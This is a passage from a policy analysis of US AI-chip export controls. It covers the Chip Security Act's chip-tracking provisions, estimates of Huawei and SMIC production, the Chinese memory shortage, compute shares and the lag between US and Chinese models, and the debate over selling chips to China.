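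Officials also may not interpret the text as directing them to require a kill switch, a feature that stops a chip outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. That excludes the 5G proposal on two counts. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other export powers could not solve the problem.

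Successive drafts of the Chip Security Act have become weaker. The original bill allowed 180 days for the main requirement (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). It also required license holders to promptly report credible signs of diversion or tampering (Office of Representative Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The committee's March text still called for a reporting duty in the final rule, but under the June text the rule only "may include" one. This is a significant loss because a tracking system that detects a missing chip is of little use if nobody has to tell BIS.

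Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. BIS could fix this in its regulations without a change to the law.

### Objections to tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia has since made its own tool compulsory for some customers, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it is still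 untested, at least against people who try to cheat.

Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in American military and government systems, or disable them. The June text exempts chips in the United States, but that helps only if Nvidia leaves the function out of the software it ships there. However, a location check needs no command that can stop the chip, so an attacker who broke into such a system might read or fake locations but would not automatically gain the power to shut down a data center. The same attacker could do far more damage to a system that uses leases, as in the 5G proposal.

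The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, argues that delay checks protect customers without enabling government surveillance. This is mostly right, because a signed reply and its travel time reveal roughly where a chip is, which the seller usually knows anyway, but nothing about the customer's data. Status data from the server can reveal more, such as how heavily the owner uses its chips, so a law meant only to locate chips should not require it.

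Chinese distrust is harder to overcome with better engineering. Beijing denounced the tracking bill together with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts in July, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, and its regulators had already questioned Nvidia about supposed back doors in the H20. Mandatory tracking could give them another reason to keep Nvidia's chips out. If Chinese buyers refused the chips, that would undermine the goal of keeping China dependent on Nvidia, though not the goal of denying China the chips. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by relying on other methods for licensed sales to China.

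In other countries, tracking might increase sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without tracking, BIS has to choose between restricting exports broadly and accepting smuggling. The June text reflects the same reasoning and would require the Commerce Department to consider looser rules for countries whose chips have a security mechanism. A Malaysian start-up that now waits for a license might accept delay checks in return for a faster decision.

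Chips that companies have already sold are the largest gap. An H100 has the necessary key, so its owner could add the function with a software update, but the June text imposes the requirement only when a chip moves to another country or changes hands. The text does let the department verify the owner and location of any covered chip that has been exported, and Nvidia can make the update a condition of new orders. None of these measures reaches chips that smugglers have already delivered to China, though these will matter less as newer chips replace them. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, chips sold before the law takes effect will provide about a quarter of it two years later.

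### A trial at scale

The Commerce Department could run a trial during its 210-day assessment. It could use the 100,000 GPUs that already run Fleet Intelligence, plus some from small operators and resellers in Southeast Asia, who more closely resemble the smugglers' usual customers. With the owners' permission, a test team would secretly move 300 of these chips to other legal sites and try to make them appear not to have moved. If the system detected all 300, the department could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of such attempts. The test team would have to be skilled and well funded for this result to be informative.

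False alarms may be the harder problem. If one chip in 1,000 wrongly raised an alarm each month, 100,000 chips would produce 1,200 alarms a year, nearly as many as the end-use checks BIS carried out in 2023. A million chips would produce 12,000. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate a much lower rate for their design, about a one-in-a-million chance of a false flag in each series of 1,000 checks, but they assume that failures are independent. A cut cable or a power failure takes a whole building offline at once. BIS could then resolve many alarms with one visit, but a smuggler could also use an outage as an excuse.

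The trial should therefore count how many alarms the operators can explain by video or by returning a chip, and how many require a visit. Inspectors would also have to visit a random sample of sites that report no problems, because a fooled system would report none either. If the system caught nearly all the moved chips within a month and left BIS with a few dozen visits a year per 100,000 chips, the department could reasonably require it everywhere. If the test team regularly fooled the system, or if most alarms needed a visit, delay checks would still help BIS decide where to send its few inspectors, but they would not justify looser export rules.

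## Whether the controls slow China or speed its own chip industry

The controls can slow China and speed the growth of its chip industry at the same time. American and allied rules on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many AI processors Chinese factories can make, while the rules on finished chips bring those factories more customers. China gains overall only if the extra customers help its chipmakers more than the lack of foreign chips, memory and machines hurts the country.

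### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei doesn't publish its output of Ascend AI processors, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. Kessler gave Congress an estimate of at most 200,000. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) considered a figure of that size far too low in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and expected 805,000, including 653,000 of the leading model, the 910C. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg's sources described a plan to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, which implies about 300,000 in 2025.

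The TSMC dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo may explain part of the difference, since Kessler may have meant only what Chinese factories could make. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million of these dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies each.

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source. The last column converts the chips at about half an H100 for each 950 and 0.77 for each 910C:

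| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and expects Nvidia to ship 23 million in the same year. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the upper end of the uncertainty range. More than 40 percent of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory.

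The true number of Ascends could be lower. Making 1.5 million chips would take about 3 million dies, but Bloomberg's sources spoke of at most 1.6 million dies for 2026. Huawei also expects only about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, that would be 600,000 chips. However, the 950PR is probably cheaper and Huawei installs many chips in its own data centers, so the revenue forecast may still be compatible with 1.5 million chips.

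Chinese designers other than Huawei add less computing power than their unit sales suggest. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's chip subsidiary has sold 470,000 AI processors, equivalent in total to only about 70,500 H100s. It also estimates that Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power of all Chinese AI chips sold so far.

Chinese customers would buy more of Huawei's chips if they could. The 910C had sold out by August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). In August 2025, a Huawei executive had said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs on computing power (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). At its conference a year later, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up, but it also moved the training version of its next chip forward by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward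 again*).

### What SMIC can make

SMIC makes nearly all the advanced chips that Huawei can't get abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below to be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these estimates conservative.

SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, so it needs repeated exposures, which slow production and create more chances for defects. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the package, Tom's Hardware reports. TSMC needs about three months for a similar process. SMIC's best mass-production process also fits only half as many transistors into a square millimeter as the process Nvidia uses for its Rubin generation.

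Defects matter most for large dies. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimeters that comes out working 70 percent of the time. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, the share of working dies at any other size is:

Yield = 0.70^(die area ÷ 137)

Only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would then work. The formula gives about 18 percent for the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies and 35 percent for the 950's dies, which are roughly 400 square millimeters. Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason, giving up some computing power per chip.

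Even at a 35 percent yield, SMIC seems to have enough capacity to make the Ascends. A wafer holds about 140 dies of that size, of which about 50 would work. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need 2.14 million working dies, two each. That takes about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 percent of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026. The controls on chipmaking machines make each Ascend weaker and more expensive, but something else limits how many Huawei can finish.

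### The shortage of memory

That limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS announced its control on HBM on December 2, 2024, after months of public discussion, and gave companies until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. Chinese companies got 13 million stacks in total, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. The control's first effect was therefore a rush of shipments that supplied Huawei through 2025 and part of 2026.

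Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei hasn't named the supplier of the HBM it ships. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high.

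Forecasters have already misjudged the effect of this shortage once. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025, because CXMT could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 of them. Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese HBM supply is similar, but it estimates that total Ascend output will be nearly twice the 2025 level. Huawei can make more chips despite the shortage because it designed the 950PR to work without HBM.

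The 950PR moves data from memory half as fast as the 910C. Huawei sells it for "prefill", the stage when a model reads a prompt, because prefill takes a lot of calculation for each byte read from memory. The chip is worse at generating the answer, because the processor then has to read the model's weights repeatedly. The HBM control thus lowered the quality of Huawei's chips as well as their number.

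Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC and Huawei could produce more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if they had enough memory. That would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of actual output. The figure is better read as an upper limit on what Huawei would have made without the control, because those chips would need 40 million stacks of HBM, three times the entire stockpile, at a time when every AI chip company was short of it.

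Epoch AI's median projection is also that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. If smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Huawei would reach about 11 percent. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least half of what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026. So China could build a large industry by the end of the decade and still be about four years behind.

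### How much computing power each country has

Chips made in China are only part of what Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk added up four sources, mostly as of the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
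| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the world's 20 million. A colleague at ChinaTalk independently estimated how much computing power it takes to train and run China's models and got nearly the same number. The ranges are wide, so some of the agreement could be luck. Rentals are the least certain item. They make up 36 percent of ChinaTalk's total but 23 percent of the Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026.

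Excluding rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents within its borders, or 9 percent of the world total. Epoch AI reached a similar estimate using customs records, which suggest that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The two estimates share some chip sales data, so they aren't fully independent.

Lists of known data centers are less useful for China. Federal Reserve (2026) staff warn that such data include only verified Chinese systems and should be treated as lower bounds. China's official statistics have wide coverage but few details. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that they gave a figure of 788 exaflops at 16 bits for June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The official statistics may miss smuggled chips, since their owners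 have little reason to report them.

Researchers can use satellite images to check single sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on the roofs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the count to estimate how much heat the buildings can remove, then how much power the servers use, and then how many Ascend chips that power would run. They estimated the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

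American computing power is also concentrated in fewer companies. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That is almost as much computing power as all the AI chips in mainland China combined, by ChinaTalk's count.

### How far behind the models are

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from these ratios. Stanford's AI Index 2026 put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percentage points, according to *US vs China*, an unsigned website that collects figures on the competition. That figure is based partly on a leaderboard where users choose between two answers, so it reflects performance on everyday questions more than on the hardest work. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months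 since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

A seven-month lag is compatible with a large hardware gap. With one seventh of the computing power and all else equal, Chinese developers would be seven months behind if algorithms improved 28-fold each year (7^(12/7) ≈ 28), a rate within the range that Barnett cites. This calculation leaves out that American companies use much of their hardware to serve customers, and that Chinese developers can learn from published American research and from the answers of American models. Comparisons of released models also miss any stronger ones that a company keeps to itself, so the real lag may be longer.

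Chinese developers' statements are mostly consistent with a shortage of chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Other Chinese technology leaders were similarly cautious that month (eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026)).

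The other complaint about Chinese chips is their software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

Chinese chips may be starting to take on more AI training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. China has enough hardware for such a cluster, since Horinger alone holds about twice as many Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train some. Nvidia still led in the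 most advanced training in July 2026, even though Chinese suppliers had passed half of the country's AI chip market (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

A lack of money also limits Chinese developers. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Scarce chips cause part of this gap, because a company can't sell AI services it lacks the hardware to run, but the rest would remain even if BIS abolished every control.

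### What American companies have lost

Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, but its revenue from data center processors fell by only 1 percent (Geopolitechs). Huang later said of the company's position in China, "we have now dropped to zero" (Tom's Hardware). Nvidia has since made some licensed sales of Hopper chips there, but they made up only about 2 percent of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia earns as much in nine or ten days as Huawei expects from AI chips in all of 2026.

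Nvidia has absorbed the loss of Chinese sales easily because other customers wanted the chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as the binding constraint on new AI data centers. While that lasts, the factory capacity that Nvidia doesn't use for China can make chips for other customers. If demand elsewhere fell, losing Chinese sales would hurt Nvidia much more.

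Economists have studied the cost to American suppliers more widely, though mostly with data from before the AI boom. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American companies that supplied a newly restricted Chinese customer with companies that didn't. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement. They lost $857 million in market value on average and about $130 billion in total, which implies roughly 150 affected suppliers. They also became less profitable and employed fewer people, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with American or allied ones.

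This is good evidence that export controls hurt the average supplier. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, because the sample includes many kinds of restricted goods, and investors who sold shares within days were guessing at the long-term damage.

Forecasts of industry-wide harm have so far been too gloomy. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that American chip companies would lose 8 percentage points of world market share within three to five years under the restrictions then in force, and 18 points after a complete break with China. Their share was about 48 percent at the time, and the Semiconductor Industry Association put it at about 50 percent in 2024. The AI boom may have hidden losses in other kinds of chips, but it also shows how much such forecasts depend on demand outside China.

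A newer simulation has the same weakness. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated in 2025 that losing the whole Chinese market would cut American chip companies' sales by $77 billion in the first year and their research spending by 24 percent. The simulation assumes that research spending falls with sales and that no other customers buy the chips China would have bought.

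### Whether the controls have made China more inventive

The evidence on Chinese innovation is mixed. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, used patent data to study Chinese companies affected by American restrictions. It found that the companies' patents declined in number and quality, partly because the companies worked less with American inventors. But patents are a poor measure of a chip industry's progress, since a company can improve its yield for years without filing one. Most of the paper's evidence also predates the present controls on AI chips.

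Huawei's spending, however, suggests that the controls are speeding up China's own chip industry. Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, raised $2.8 billion. Huawei probably would not have built factories and a machine company if it could still order from TSMC.

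Huawei's engineers have also worked on problems that don't require the best lithography, such as networking. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends at full speed, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs. A Huawei system with 8,192 Ascends is due at the end of 2026. Chips at opposite ends of that larger system have to share connections, so its performance will depend on how well the software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips.

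The other is stacking. Huawei plans to split a processor across two layers of silicon bonded face to face, a design it calls LogicFolding. Huawei says a phone chip made this way in 2026 has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter of footprint than its predecessor and uses 41 percent less power. Export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines needed. China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

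Large AI chips are much harder to stack because they have more defects and run hotter, and Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend before 2030. Nvidia is likely to stack processors in 2028, on a better process. Somala and Bye knew of Huawei's faster schedule when they concluded, in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), that the company was unlikely to catch up. The controls have clearly increased China's effort to develop its own chips, but so far the results haven't made up for the machines and memory it lacks.

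### Why the cause is hard to isolate

China wanted its own chip industry long before BIS restricted AI chips. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 it set a target of making 70 percent of the chips it needed by 2025. Some of the factories now attributed to the controls would exist anyway. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so its effort to develop chips without TSMC predates the October 2022 controls on Nvidia's chips and will continue even if Nvidia sells H200s to China.

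In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (2026) attributes Nvidia's lost market share to both geopolitics and self-reliance. Beijing has restricted purchases of the H20 and H200 even when Washington allowed them, so market share alone doesn't show how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies would have bought under looser American rules.

The controls take time to affect production, so early results can be misleading. Until 2026, Huawei could use TSMC dies and Samsung memory acquired before the rules took effect or in violation of them. A comparison of 2022 with 2025 would therefore show Chinese AI chip production growing quickly under the controls, but leave out the shortage that followed. Chinese companies also stockpiled chipmaking machines while the Dutch and Japanese controls were pending.

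Better software hides the controls' effect on Chinese models. DeepSeek and others found ways to train and run models with less hardware, and the shortage of chips probably encouraged this work. But the same methods help American developers once published, and would have been valuable in China even if chips were plentiful.

Researchers could better isolate the effect of the controls by comparing AI processors with chips that China also encourages its companies to make but the United States has never restricted, such as simple power and sensor chips. If Chinese companies gained market share just as quickly in those chips, industrial policy would explain most of the change. If they gained share much faster in AI processors, and the gains began soon after each new rule, the controls would be the more likely cause. The comparison would need customs and sales data for many products and would have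 to account for AI processors being harder to make.

### One set of facts, two readings

The two American camps mostly agree on these figures and disagree about what they mean:

| Fact | Reading in favor of denial | Reading in favor of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 910C is sold out | Imported Nvidia chips would add to China's total | Huawei has a full order book and money for its next chip |
| Chinese suppliers have over half the market | They have a large share of a market short of chips | Nvidia is losing developers who may never return |
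| Chinese models are months behind | Smuggled and rented chips kept the gap small | Denial has failed to buy a long lead |
| Huawei makes under 4 percent as much as Nvidia | The controls work | Huawei is too weak for a few H200s to matter |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* quantifies the first argument for denial. It estimates that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is consistent with Epoch AI's projection that China could make about a million H100-equivalents a year using Chinese memory. Even the 879,000 chips BIS had approved by May 2026 would equal Huawei's entire output for the year if they were all H200s.

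The same article overstates the gap when it claims that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei in 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, a small fraction of what Nvidia will ship this year, but a hundred times that is 88 million, almost four times Nvidia's shipments.

The best argument for selling chips to China concerns later years, when Chinese factories may no longer be short of memory. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese companies under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the US government enforces limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

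| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese chipmaking grows at the same speed under both policies, the stricter one leaves a larger American lead. Supporters of sales would object that strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow faster. But even if the stricter policy led to fast growth and the looser one to slow growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under both. In 2027, the lead would still be larger under the stricter policy.

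The objection still has some merit. In the first case China would reach 2030 with a strong chip industry of its own, and in the second it would still depend on American clouds. Someone who cares most about the 2030s could reasonably choose the second. People who expect AI systems to start building their successors within a few years see the choice differently. As Rhodium Group describes the debate, they think whoever leads at that point could gain a decisive advantage, while Huang and others regard AI systems building their successors as one more step in ordinary progress.

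### Findings that would favor each side

Several measurements by the end of 2028 could move a fair-minded reader:

| Measurement | Would favor denial | Would favor sales |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's yearly output with Chinese memory | About 1 million H100-equivalents or fewer | Several million |
| Ascend orders when large numbers of H200s arrive | Huawei still sells every chip | Huawei loses orders or cuts prices |
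| Lag of the best Chinese models | More than a year | A few months, with training on Chinese chips |
| Ascends sold abroad | Very few | Large clusters in several countries |

Orders for Huawei's chips are the most direct test of whether H200 sales hold the company back, but Beijing could prevent that test by continuing to ration imports. If Beijing let in several hundred thousand H200s and Huawei's waiting list stayed as long as before, the H200s would have added to China's computing power without taking business from Huawei.

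Teardowns can show where the memory comes from. If TechInsights or another laboratory opened new 950DTs in 2027 and found CXMT's HBM in most of them, the shortage would be ending earlier than Downing's report suggests. If it found Samsung or SK Hynix stacks instead, smugglers would still be making up the shortfall.

The lag between models is harder to interpret. If Chinese developers caught up by training on smuggled or licensed Nvidia chips, that would show the controls leaked, not that they had created a rival to Nvidia. Researchers therefore need to know which chips a developer used, but developers don't always disclose this.

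Huawei's Horinger site will give a public sign of the company's progress. Epoch AI's directory entry, *Huawei Horinger*, projects that the site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, mostly through one building designed for up to 100,000 Ascend 950s. Satellite images would show whether the building opened on time, but not whether Huawei had enough chips to fill it.
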